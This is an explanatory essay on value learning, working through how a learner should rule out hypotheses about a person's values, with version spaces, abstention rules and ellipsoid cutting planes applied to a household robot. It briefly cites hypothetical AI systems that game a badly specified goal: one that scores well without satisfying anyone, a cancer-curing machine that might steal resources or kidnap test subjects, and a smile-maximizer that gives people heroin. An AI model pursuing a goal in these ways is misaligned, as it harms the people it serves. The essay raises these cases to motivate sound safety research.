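# When to rule out a hypothesis about human values in value learning

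## Learning values from evidence, and what ruling one out means

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out what people want from evidence, such as their choices and corrections, instead of from goals that programmers write in advance. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defines a value learner as an agent that can learn and maximize a utility function it does not have at the start, so long as its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Machine-learning researchers more often write of a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or outcomes, and the two are close enough to treat as one. Dewey's agent starts with "a pool of possible utility functions" (quoted on LessWrong, a discussion forum on AI and rationality) and assigns a probability to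 each. Each function in the pool is a value hypothesis, a candidate account of what a person wants, and the whole pool is the hypothesis space. Any such learner needs a rule for when to drop a hypothesis, and some learners cannot restore one they have dropped.

For some tasks, nobody needs to learn the reward. In chess, for example, it is 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Rewards for housework are harder to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that it isn't clear how to define one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and that a simple attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. Gaps in a written goal have worse consequences when the system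 is very capable. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a machine whose only task is to eliminate cancerous cells without harming the patient. That goal doesn't exclude stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Soares compares the problem to recognizing cats in video, where people can't write out the rule but can train a system on labelled examples.

Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to infer a reward function from human behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it, whereas the inverse method starts from behaviour, assumes that it is good by the person's own standards, and infers a reward for which it would be good. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem to machine learning, but economists were already using closely related mathematics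 to infer people's preferences from their choices over time. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe how a Google Maps team used 110 million trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell made this their central issue. The extreme case is a reward of zero for every outcome, which makes any behaviour optimal, so no observation can count against it. They proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but it also sets aside other rewards without any evidence against them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds the possibility of human error, using the example of a shopper called Ben who takes a can of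 anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

Learning by watching people is also limited in practice because they can't always show what they want. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) note in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of a robot arm with many joints, or even to give a motion a numerical score. Picking the better of two motions is much easier. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, which took them three to five seconds on average. Between half an hour and five hours of these comparisons was enough to train agents on most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried. Pairwise preferences are the cleanest evidence for thinking about ruling out hypotheses, because each one is a single bit with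 an obvious meaning.

### A robot with two weights

Take a household robot that carries things from room to room. Its owner's reward function has the form

reward = w1 × speed + w2 × care for belongings,

where w1 and w2 each lie between -1 and 1. The robot can measure speed and care. It does not have the weights, so each pair (w1, w2) is a value hypothesis and the hypothesis space is a square. Real owners care about noise and a hundred other things, but two weights fit on a sheet of paper, and the form itself is standard. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, use a weighted sum of features for a robot that carries coffee, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a person's whole value system as a weighted sum. The chores are realistic too. Jain, Sharma and colleagues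 (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, taught robots from user feedback on jobs such as moving a glass of water upright, without jerks and away from electronics.

The robot shows its owner two ways to bring in a tray. The short route passes close to a vase and scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for care. The long route goes round the furniture and scores 0.4 and 0.8. The owner picks the long one. If the choice reflects the owner's values, then

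0.4 w1 + 0.8 w2 ≥ 0.9 w1 + 0.2 w2, which simplifies to w2 ≥ 0.83 w1.

Here is how four of the weight pairs fare:

| Weights (w1, w2) | Reward, short route | Reward, long route | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.56 | short |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.76 | long |
| -0.9, -0.5 | -0.91 | -0.76 | long |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | either |

The choice counts against the pair in the top row, which puts speed first, and against every other pair on the wrong side of the line w2 = 0.83 w1. These make up half the square. The remaining pairs still represent very different values. They include the sensible care-first pair (0.3, 0.8), a pair for an owner who mildly wants the vase broken and hates speed even more, and (0, 0), the all-zero reward, which no comparison can exclude.

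### What "ruling out" can mean

"Counts against" was deliberately vague, because a learner can do quite different things with the speed-first pair after that answer.

The learner can keep a set of weight pairs and permanently delete every pair that contradicts an answer. If it does this with every answer, the remaining pairs form what computer scientists call a version space. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a modern system of this type in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, with neural networks in place of the two weights. Each round keeps only the pairs from the previous set that satisfy the new answers, so the set can shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow.

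Or the learner can make the pair less probable. This requires a model of how often people choose against their own values. Christiano and colleagues assume that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)),

where R1 and R2 are the total rewards of the two clips under the hypothesis in question. (They use the formula to fit a reward model, and do not keep a running probability for every candidate, but it serves both purposes.) Put the numbers from the table in. Under the speed-first pair (0.8, 0.3), the owner had a 45% chance of picking the long route anyway; under the care-first pair (0.3, 0.8), a 58% chance. By Bayes' rule, which reweights hypotheses according to how well they predicted the evidence, the odds of speed-first against care-first fall by about a quarter. That is all. Starting from even odds, the owner would have to make the same choice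 independently 26 times before they dropped below one in a thousand. The deleting learner got rid of the speed-first pair after one answer. And a hypothesis with a tiny probability can climb back if later answers favour it, so calling it ruled out is a decision by whoever sets the threshold.

A hypothesis can also drop out without being deleted or found improbable, if it stops affecting what the robot does. Suppose the robot gives 70% probability to the weights (0.8, 0.3) and 30% to the care-first pair, (0.3, 0.8), and picks the route with the highest expected reward. The average weights are (0.65, 0.45), the short route scores 0.675 against 0.62, and the robot goes past the vase. It would do the same without the care-first pair, which needs a probability above 40% to change this decision. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) show in an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* that maximizing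 expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is the same as planning with the average one, so the learner's uncertainty goes unused.

Their own planner instead draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. In the tray example, the short route's worst score is 0.43 and the long route's is 0.56, so the robot goes round the furniture. The planner ignores the probabilities of the sampled weights, so a care-first pair at 1% would affect the decision as much as one at 30%, provided it was in the sample. An improbable hypothesis can therefore change a decision, and a more probable one can leave it unchanged. This makes "the system has ruled out X" ambiguous until someone specifies whether X has a low probability, has no influence on the decision, or has been deleted. In what follows, elimination means removing a hypothesis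 so that it no longer affects what the system does. Deletion guarantees this, while a low probability or an averaging planner may produce it for some decisions and not for others.

### Two mistakes with different prices

A learner can keep a false hypothesis too long, or it can rule out the true one. Suppose the owner's real weights are (0.3, 0.8), but the owner is distracted and taps the short route by mistake. A deleting learner rules out every weight pair above the line, including the true one. The owner notices, asks for the same question again and answers it correctly, but this doesn't restore the true weights. The learner rules out every pair below the line too, leaving only the pairs on the line, for which the two routes are exactly equal.

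Xie and colleagues prove in general that, in the basic form of their method, a single false answer in a batch excludes the person's true reward from the hypothesis space in every later round. More data cannot restore it, because each new answer can only remove more hypotheses.

The opposite mistake, keeping a false hypothesis, does less harm per day, but the harm adds up. A robot that still takes the speed-first pair seriously has to ask more questions and may take precautions against a possibility that isn't real. Xie and colleagues conjecture, but did not measure, that more conservative elimination generally requires more questions because each round removes less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their worst-case planner avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones. People may also stop answering. Soares pictures a system that spends its first week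 asking its programmers about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks whether happy-looking humanoids need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Still, keeping a false hypothesis is easier to correct than ruling out a true one, because one more good answer can remove the false hypothesis as long as someone is answering, while no answer can restore the true one if the set only shrinks.

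The harm from deleting the true weights depends on which nearby weights survive. When the two options are almost equally good, one of the cases where Xie and colleagues expect mistakes, the boundary runs close to the true weights, and the neighbours just across it rank nearly everything the same way. Losing the exact truth then hardly matters. The tray mistake is worse because the owner's preference was clear, so the whole region around the true weights was deleted too. Christiano and colleagues expect people to make errors of this sort. They assume a 10% chance that an answer is random, because they think human raters err at a constant rate however large the difference between the clips. A designer can reduce the problem by storing all the answers and rebuilding the set when something looks wrong, but nobody may notice the mistake until the vase has fallen.

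### Caution in what is kept and caution in what is done

Caution about belief concerns which hypotheses the learner keeps and how much evidence it requires before dropping one, while caution about action concerns what it does with the hypotheses it has kept. If data were unlimited, only caution about belief would be needed, since the robot could wait to act until it had learned everything. But it has to put the tray somewhere tonight. Shah's *What Is Ambitious Value Learning?* lists choosing actions before the learned utility function has converged among the practical problems that assuming unlimited data hides.

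Caution that comes from a settled belief and caution that comes from uncertainty can be hard to tell apart from outside, as Losey and O'Malley's coffee robot shows. The user pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop, which also moves it away from a nearby table. A robot that keeps only the single most likely set of preferences will avoid both from then on, although the user may not mind coffee being carried over the table. A robot that tracks its uncertainty recognizes that the push is good evidence about the laptop but poor evidence about the table. If no more corrections are coming, it avoids the table as well, to be safe, so both robots take the same path. They behave differently only when the user is still around, because the robot that tracks its uncertainty can then set up a situation that tests the table preference, while the other has no reason to.

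A learner can also be careful about belief but careless in planning, or the reverse. The robot that held the care-first pair at 30% but planned with average weights is an example of the first, and it went past the vase. The reverse fails more thoroughly. After the owner's mistaken tap, the deleting learner keeps only weight pairs that rank the short route at least as high as the long one. A worst-case planner using those pairs also picks the short route, because it can guard only against hypotheses the learner has kept.

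## Version spaces: keeping every hypothesis that fits

The version space, the set of hypotheses that no answer has contradicted, goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, applied it to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. For a hypothesis space H and a set of examples D, each with its correct label,

version space = all h in H such that h(x) = the label of x, for every x in D.

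This definition does not favour simple or probable hypotheses. If the answers are correct and the true hypothesis is in H to begin with, it is never ruled out.

### Narrowing from both sides

In a large hypothesis space, listing every hypothesis that fits the data is impractical, so Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm stores only the most specific and most general ones. His textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* demonstrates the algorithm by learning on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport, which is effectively a value-learning problem. Six attributes describe a day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast. Sky has three possible values and the others have two, so there are 96 kinds of day. A hypothesis is a list of conditions that a day must meet, such as "sunny, strong wind", and attributes missing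 from the list don't matter. There are 973 hypotheses of this form, including "no day at all".

The specific boundary starts at "no day" and the general boundary at "every day". When Aldo enjoys a day, the algorithm loosens the specific boundary just enough to include that day and drops any general hypothesis that excludes it. When he doesn't enjoy a day, the algorithm tightens the general boundary just enough to exclude that day and drops any specific hypothesis that includes it.

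| Day | Enjoyed? | Most specific | Most general | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | no day | every day | 973 |
| 1. Sunny, warm, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, steady forecast | yes | days exactly like this one | every day | 64 |
| 2. The same with high humidity | yes | day 1 without the humidity condition | every day | 32 |
| 3. Rainy, cold, high humidity, strong wind, warm water, changing forecast | no | unchanged | three: "sunny", "warm air", "steady forecast" | 28 |
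| 4. Sunny, warm, high humidity, strong wind, cool water, changing forecast | yes | "sunny, warm air, strong wind" | two: "sunny", "warm air" | 6 |

Day 3 shows how the two boundaries work together. "Normal humidity" would also have excluded that day, but it isn't added to the general boundary because it excludes day 2 as well, which Aldo enjoyed. On day 4 he enjoys himself under a changing forecast, which rules out "steady forecast". Six hypotheses remain. Three are in the last row, and the other three lie between them: "sunny, warm air", "sunny, strong wind" and "warm air, strong wind".

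### Twenty questions and the attic

The learner can rule out hypotheses faster if it chooses which days to ask about, instead of taking Aldo's days in the order they come. If it asks about a sunny, warm day with light wind, three of the six remaining hypotheses predict that Aldo will enjoy it and three predict that he won't, so either answer removes half. If every question splits the hypotheses evenly, N/2^k of the original N remain after k answers, so log2 N answers, rounded up, leave one. Mitchell compares this to the game of twenty questions. Ten answers are enough for 973 hypotheses and twenty for a million.

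That is remarkably cheap, but few learners get to pick their questions so freely, and the guarantees for the others are weaker in ways that matter for values. Ordinary machine learning relies on uniform convergence. The learner sees m random examples, picks a hypothesis that fits them, and then faces new cases from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most

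(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With a million hypotheses, about 1,700 examples are enough to bring the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But this guarantee doesn't hold when new cases come from a different distribution than the examples, and a capable AI system will create situations that nobody anticipated when collecting the examples.

Online learning doesn't assume that cases come from a common source. They arrive one at a time, possibly chosen by an adversary, and the learner has to predict each label before seeing the answer. If it always goes with the majority of its version space, every mistake removes at least half the remaining hypotheses, so a learner that starts with a million makes at most 19 mistakes. But Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) note in *Knows What It Knows* that there is no bound on when the last mistake might come. The household robot could carry trays and sort the post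 correctly for ten years, then burn the family letters when asked to clear out the attic. The mistake bound would still hold. It counts a burnt letter and a misplaced cup as one mistake each, and doesn't indicate which will come next.

In active learning, the system looks in advance for cases on which the surviving hypotheses disagree and asks about them. Consider a toy medical system with four value hypotheses: cancer is good, cancer is bad, QALYs are good, and QALYs are bad. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by the person's health.) The system asks whether removing a tumour is good. The programmer answers yes, which rules out "cancer is good" and "QALYs are bad". The system then asks whether killing everyone is good. The programmer answers no, which rules out "cancer is bad", because killing everyone would end cancer. Only "QALYs are good" is left. Two answers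 were enough for four hypotheses, as expected from the halving argument.

The example depends on the second question, which is an odd one to ask. "Cancer is bad" and "QALYs are good" agree about most of what happens in a hospital, so a learner could read ordinary medical records for years without telling them apart. If it had settled on "cancer is bad" after the first answer, it would have made no mistakes until it killed everyone. The example also assumes that an acceptable hypothesis is on the list, and that the system and the programmer mean the same thing by "killing everyone".

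### One exception at a time

For some hypothesis spaces, no question splits the hypotheses well. Suppose a space contains the correct rule h, which labels every possible action good or bad, and, for each action x, a rule that differs from h only on x. A question about any action eliminates only the one hypothesis that disagrees with h about it. Narrowing N hypotheses down to h therefore takes N − 1 answers. For a million hypotheses, that is 999,999 answers, compared with 20 if each answer halved the set.

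A designer who wants a very general learner will run into this even without intending to. If the hypothesis space contains every computer program, as it does in the idealized prediction method called Solomonoff induction, it contains both h and a version of h with a line added to make a single exception. Human values have exceptions too. For example, an owner may want every door in the house shut at night except the nursery door.

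*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) defines a general measure of the problem, called the star number. It is the largest number s for which there are s cases, a central hypothesis, and s other hypotheses that each disagree with the central one on exactly one of those s cases, with a different case for each hypothesis. A rule with a single cut-off, such as "the music is too loud above this volume", has a star number of 2. A rule with two ends, such as "the room is comfortable between these temperatures", has an infinite star number, because the comfortable range could be a tiny interval around any temperature. Linear separators in two or more dimensions, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off, also have an infinite star number.

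These are worst cases, and they depend on which questions are available. A robot that can make up its own pairs of tray routes can often place its cuts where it wants them. Assuming that the comfortable range covers at least a tenth of the dial also helps, because it lowers the star number from infinity to between 20 and 22. But that assumption rules out every narrower range before the owner has answered any questions.

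Another reply is to act on the simple rule until an exception turns up. Nelson Goodman's riddle presents a version of this problem. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so perhaps all emeralds are green, or perhaps they are "grue", meaning green if examined before some date and blue otherwise, with a separate hypothesis for each date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains that someone who conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears will settle on the truth whichever hypothesis is correct, while someone who always expects the next emerald to be blue will never settle if they are all green. This is a good reason to bet on simple rules, and it doesn't require ruling out the others. But anyone who acts on the simple rule will still get the first exception wrong. That mistake is harmless with emeralds but may not be in the attic.

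Hypotheses that allow any finite number of exceptions are worse still. The encyclopedia gives the example of two rival hypotheses, "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black". No finite number of swans contradicts either, so a version space would keep both forever. The encyclopedia suggests switching to the rival when more than 70% of the swans seen so far support it, and switching back if the balance changes. Learning values stated as "usually" or "other things being equal" requires a rule of this sort, because contradiction alone will never eliminate such hypotheses.

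### Answering only when the survivors agree

A learner can be useful before it has narrowed its hypotheses to one. In Aldo's case, all six survivors predict that he will enjoy a sunny, warm day with strong wind and cool water, and all six predict that he won't enjoy a cold, rainy one, so the learner can give both answers with full confidence. On a sunny but cold day with strong wind, two survivors predict yes and four predict no. A majority vote would answer no, while the unanimity rule abstains because it answers only when all the survivors agree. Since the truth is among the survivors, any answer they all agree on must be correct, so the unanimity rule never errs.

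Li and colleagues built a theory of learning around this idea. In their "knows what it knows" framework, an adversary chooses the cases. For each case, the learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", in which case it sees an observation of the correct output. One inaccurate prediction counts as failure. The learner must keep its probability of failure below a set level and its number of "I don't know" answers under a fixed bound.

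Their opening example is close to the tray robot. An agent crosses a network over and over by one of three paths, and the cost of each step is a weighted sum of three features with unknown weights. After one trip along the middle path, weights of (1, 1, 1) fit every cost it has seen. They also predict that the middle path is the cheapest, at 13 against 14 for each of the others. An agent that adopts these weights takes the middle path forever, although the top path really costs 12. A more careful agent works out which costs its data determine and which they leave open. It finds that one step on the top path is still open, tries that path, and gets the weights right. (Trying things out is fine with paths. With untested actions on people, the agent would do better to ask.)

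With N hypotheses and noise-free answers, the unanimity rule abstains at most N − 1 times, because the answer after each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another always prevents them. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the rule abstains at most 379 times. Memorizing the outcome for every possible crowd could take over a million abstentions.

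When cases come at random instead of from an adversary, the corresponding theory is selective classification. It measures a learner by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and by its error rate on those cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, prove that the unanimity rule has the highest coverage of any method that guarantees zero error. If another method answers a case on which two survivors disagree, the survivor it contradicts might be true, so the method can't guarantee zero error.

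They also work out what the guarantee costs. When there are at least as many possible cases as hypotheses, coverage after m random examples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

This is the earlier formula with N ln 2 in place of ln N. With a million hypotheses, about 1,700 examples were enough for a learner that answers everything and errs less than 1% of the time. To be sure of answering 99% of cases with no errors takes about 69 million. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a hypothesis space where this bound is tight up to a constant factor, so a better analysis could improve it there only by a constant factor.

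*Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, uses the same kind of hypothesis space as the point-exception problem to show how badly the unanimity rule can do. Each hypothesis labels a single case positive and all the others negative. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 cases, and the learner may have to abstain on all but one of them. A learner that guesses "negative" every time makes only one mistake, which identifies the correct hypothesis.

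A learner with an infinite hypothesis space can remain unable to classify new cases however many examples it sees. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a distribution of cases for which linear classifiers have zero coverage after any finite number of examples, so the learner abstains on essentially everything. Mitchell's chapter shows that the same problem arises when the hypothesis space includes every possible hypothesis. Suppose it contains all 2^96 sets of days that Aldo might enjoy. For each surviving hypothesis that labels an unseen day good, another differs only in labelling that day bad, so the vote on every unseen day is tied. This learner rules out nothing prematurely, but it can only classify days that Aldo has already labelled.

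*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with single cut-offs, the unanimity rule abstains at most about 2 log T times in T random cases, which is very few. In general, without any assumption about how often different cases occur, abstentions become rare only if the star number is finite, which it isn't for most hypothesis spaces of interest. Suppose an owner wants the heating on during two stretches of the day and the second hardly ever comes up. The second stretch could be anywhere, so the unanimity rule keeps abstaining. Goel and colleagues suggest answering "yes" between two known yeses and "no" between two known noes, and abstaining otherwise. This learner is sometimes wrong, but each mistake reveals a stretch it had missed, so the number of mistakes depends on the number of stretches and not on how long the robot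 runs.

Sayedi and colleagues let the learner side with the majority of hypotheses whenever few enough disagree. If the learner is permitted one mistake, the maximum number of abstentions falls from N − 1 to about the square root of 2N, which for a million hypotheses is a drop from 999,999 to 1,414. I would take that trade for a robot that carries trays. It looks much worse for an irreversible decision, because the learner is overriding hundreds of hypotheses that no answer has contradicted, and its one permitted mistake can come at any time.

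### A tight boundary around "yes"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of caution, the conservative concept. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment, defines it as a simple boundary around the positive examples that lets in as little as possible. Suppose someone labels 3, 5, 13 and 19 as instances of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 as non-instances. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also lets in −1 and astronomically large numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the tightest, but it isn't simple, and a system that used it could never do anything new.

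The motivating case is an AI system that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things was a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poisoned burritos. Adding one poisoned burrito as a counterexample would not rule out the rest, because there are many poisons. A narrow rule might exclude them all without anyone having to list them, because none of the five burritos was poisonous.

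Mitchell's chapter includes a simpler algorithm, Find-S, which differs from a version space by keeping only the most specific hypothesis that fits and treating everything outside it as negative. After Aldo's four days, that hypothesis is "sunny, warm air, strong wind". It accepts exactly the days that all six surviving hypotheses accept, so Find-S is as careful about accepting days as the unanimity rule. But Find-S classifies a sunny, warm day with light wind as negative, even though the surviving hypotheses split three against three. This is cautious in practice, but it selects one hypothesis out of six with no evidence against the other five. A later day that Aldo enjoys can still widen the rule, but the algorithm has no step for asking him about such a day.

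Whether a narrow "yes" is safe also depends on what happens after a "no". A narrow "yes" is a sensible default for making burritos, where the worst result of a "no" is a missed dinner. But if the household robot has a conservative concept of an emergency, built from five examples, it may leave its owner on the floor after a fall because none of the examples involved one.

Arbital doesn't present the idea as a full solution. In one of its examples, a system whose goal is to produce smiles sticks to familiar means, such as giving people heroin instead of inventing a new drug. Powerful optimization might also find something dangerous inside the boundary. One suggested safeguard is for the system to flag any unusual step in its plan for a person to check, which brings back some of the asking that the narrow rule had left out. But a learner with only the narrow rule would be poor at choosing what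 to flag. Find-S places both the cold, rainy day and the warm day with light wind outside the boundary, with nothing to distinguish them. The version space shows that the remaining hypotheses all reject the first but disagree about the second, so only the second is worth asking about.

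## Cutting planes: removing part of the space with each correction

Aldo's 973 hypotheses fit in a list, but the household robot's hypotheses don't, because its two weights can each take any value between -1 and 1. The robot can instead use geometry to track what its owner's answers have excluded, since each answer about a weighted sum rules out every pair of weights on one side of a straight line.

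Suppose a person prefers option A to option B. Write x_A and x_B for the feature scores of the two options and w for a list of weights. The preference means that

w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The robot can measure the scores, so only the weights are unknown, and the inequality is linear in them. The weights that satisfy it fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and deleting the other side is a half-space cut. The boundary is a line for two weights and a plane for three. Nobody can picture it for ten, but the algebra stays the same.

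The robot's possible weights form a square, with speed (w1) running from left to right and care (w2) from bottom to top. The long tray route minus the short one is (-0.5, 0.6), which gives the line w2 = 0.83 w1 through the middle of the square. By choosing the long route, the owner removed everything below that line. Now the robot shows two ways of laying the table, one of which is better by 0.6 for speed and by 0.5 for care. An owner who picks the better way removes everything to the lower left of a second line, which crosses the first at right angles. That leaves a quarter of the square, a wedge that opens upwards and contains the care-first pair (0.3, 0.8). The second answer also removes the pair (-0.9, -0.5), for the owner who mildly wants the vase broken, which the first answer had left in. If the robot keeps finding questions that split the wedge down the middle, ten answers in all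 narrow it to about a third of a degree.

Both lines pass through (0, 0), and so does the line from any other comparison of this kind, because doubling all the weights doesn't change any preference. From the answers, the robot can learn how the owner trades speed against care, but not how much either matters compared with something outside the formula. To learn that, it needs comparisons that include something whose value it already knows.

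### Acting on the centre of an ellipsoid

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for the same person through a long series of tasks. The reward in each task has two parts. The agent knows the task reward, R, which might give points for parking a car. It doesn't know the person's own reward, w*, which stays the same across tasks and covers things like courtesy to other drivers. Parking neatly but blocking in another car scores well on R and badly on w*. Because R provides a fixed scale, the cuts no longer have to pass through (0, 0).

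For each task, the agent proposes a behaviour. If the proposal falls short of the best behaviour by no more than a tolerance ε, the person does nothing. A larger shortfall counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour. The agent tries to make as few mistakes as possible over the whole series of tasks, even if an adversary picks them.

The agent keeps track of w* with an ellipsoid, a ball stretched or squashed along some directions (with two weights, an ellipse). The first ellipsoid is large enough to contain every list of weights between -1 and 1. The agent acts as though the weights at the centre, c, were the person's own. After a mistake, it subtracts its own feature scores from the demonstrated ones to get Δ. It then cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre and keeps the weights w for which (w − c) · Δ ≥ 0. The smallest ellipsoid containing that half becomes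 the new ellipsoid, and the agent acts on its centre. Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Rational Behavior*, had already used the ellipsoid method to predict the choices of someone with an unknown objective, such as a shopper on a budget.

The true weights are always in the half that the agent keeps. The demonstration beat the agent's behaviour by more than ε, so (w* + R) · Δ > ε. The agent's behaviour was the best one according to the centre, so (c + R) · Δ ≤ 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives

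(w* − c) · Δ > ε.

The true weights w* are therefore on the right side of the cut by a margin. Any weights w that the cut removes have (w − c) · Δ < 0, so (w* − w) · Δ > ε. In the scaling that Amin and colleagues use, the absolute values of Δ's entries add up to at most 2, so w differs from w* by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. This margin exists because the person ignores small shortfalls. If the person corrected every shortfall, however small, a cut could pass arbitrarily close to the true weights.

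### Counting the mistakes

The bound on mistakes follows from a standard result about ellipsoids. With d weights, the smallest ellipsoid around half of an old one has at most

e^(−1/(2(d+1)))

of the old volume. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. However many cuts follow, the last one still contains a ball of radius ε/4, because the cuts never reach the neighbourhood of w*. (The radius is ε/4 instead of ε/2 because w* might be in a corner of the starting cube.) The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so after M mistakes

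M / (2(d+1)) ≤ d ln(√d) − d ln(ε/4),

and therefore

M ≤ 2d(d+1) ln(4√d / ε).

This limit is O(d² log(d/ε)), meaning that it grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), apart from a constant factor. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent makes at most 48 mistakes for two weights, 1,064 for ten and about 121,000 for a hundred. Tightening the tolerance raises the limit much less than adding weights does. With ten weights, reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raises the limit only to 1,571.

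Amin and colleagues prove that some sequences of tasks force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). In each round, their adversary offers a choice between doing nothing and an option that involves only one weight, and sets the task reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. Each round halves the range of one weight. The agent makes about d/2 mistakes in each pass through all the weights, and the adversary can make about log(1/ε) passes. This leaves room for another algorithm to reduce the number of mistakes by a factor of roughly d.

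If the agent chooses the tasks, it needs only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, however many weights there are. Suppose each weight is the person's own reward for being in a particular state. The agent sets up an environment where the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth zero, and adds a task reward to each state. Staying shows that the state's total reward is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. One demonstration covers every state, so the agent can run a binary search on all of them at once, and seven demonstrations bring every weight to within 0.01. With a thousand states, each demonstration contains a thousand yes-or-no answers, so the person still supplies about d log(1/ε) bits of information in total. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of tasks is a strong assumption. A household robot, for example, can't rebuild the house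 to create the task it needs.

In another setting, the person demonstrates a single run of a task whose outcome depends partly on chance. One run might be unrepresentative, so the agent collects a batch of mistakes, adds up the differences, and makes one cut for the whole batch instead of cutting after each mistake. This raises the limit on mistakes by a factor of about 1/ε², or a hundredfold at a tolerance (ε) of 0.1. That is a large increase, but a cut based on one unlucky run could permanently remove the true weights.

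### What the ellipsoid lets back in

Half an ellipsoid isn't an ellipsoid, so the agent has to replace it with a larger ellipsoid that contains it. If the agent starts with a disc and keeps the right-hand half, the smallest ellipse around that half is two-thirds as wide as the disc and 1.15 times as tall. Its area is about 0.77 of the disc's, instead of 0.5. Of the extra 0.27, 0.12 lies outside the disc and 0.15 lies in the left-hand half, so the agent readmits nearly a third of the hypotheses that the answer contradicted.

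Letting hypotheses back in doesn't weaken the guarantee, which requires only that the true weights stay inside the region and that its volume fall by a fixed factor with each mistake. Adding hypotheses can't remove the true weights, and the volume result already allows for the rounding. The agent then has to store only a centre and a shape, and can discard its records of past answers.

Unlike a version space, however, this ellipsoid can include hypotheses that earlier corrections ruled out, so its centre can contradict an earlier answer. Suppose one correction shows that a weight is above 0, and the next two each show that it is lower than the agent's current guess. Starting from the disc, the agent's guesses for this weight are 0, 1/3, 1/9 and then -1/27. The last guess is on the wrong side of the first cut, so if the first task recurs, the agent will repeat its first mistake. The bound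 still holds because it counts repeated mistakes, but the owner may reasonably feel that they had already settled the matter.

The ellipsoid also shrinks slowly when there are many weights. With d = 10, each cut leaves at most e^(−1/22) of the volume, or about 0.956, so a millionfold reduction is guaranteed only after 22 × ln(1,000,000), or about 304 cuts. Twenty perfect halvings would achieve the same. Spread evenly over ten directions, a millionfold reduction narrows each one by only a factor of about four, so a weight that started anywhere between -1 and 1 still has a range about half a unit wide.

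### Forty-eight mistakes of any size

Like the mistake bound for majority voting, the limit of 48 mistakes for the household robot counts small and disastrous mistakes alike. This is more serious here because the agent plans using only the weights at the ellipsoid's centre. The first centre is (0, 0), which gives neither speed nor care any value of its own, so a task reward for quick delivery sends the robot straight past the vase. The initial ellipsoid also contains many weights under which this plan is terrible. They affect later centres but not the current plan, whereas a pessimistic policy would take them into account.

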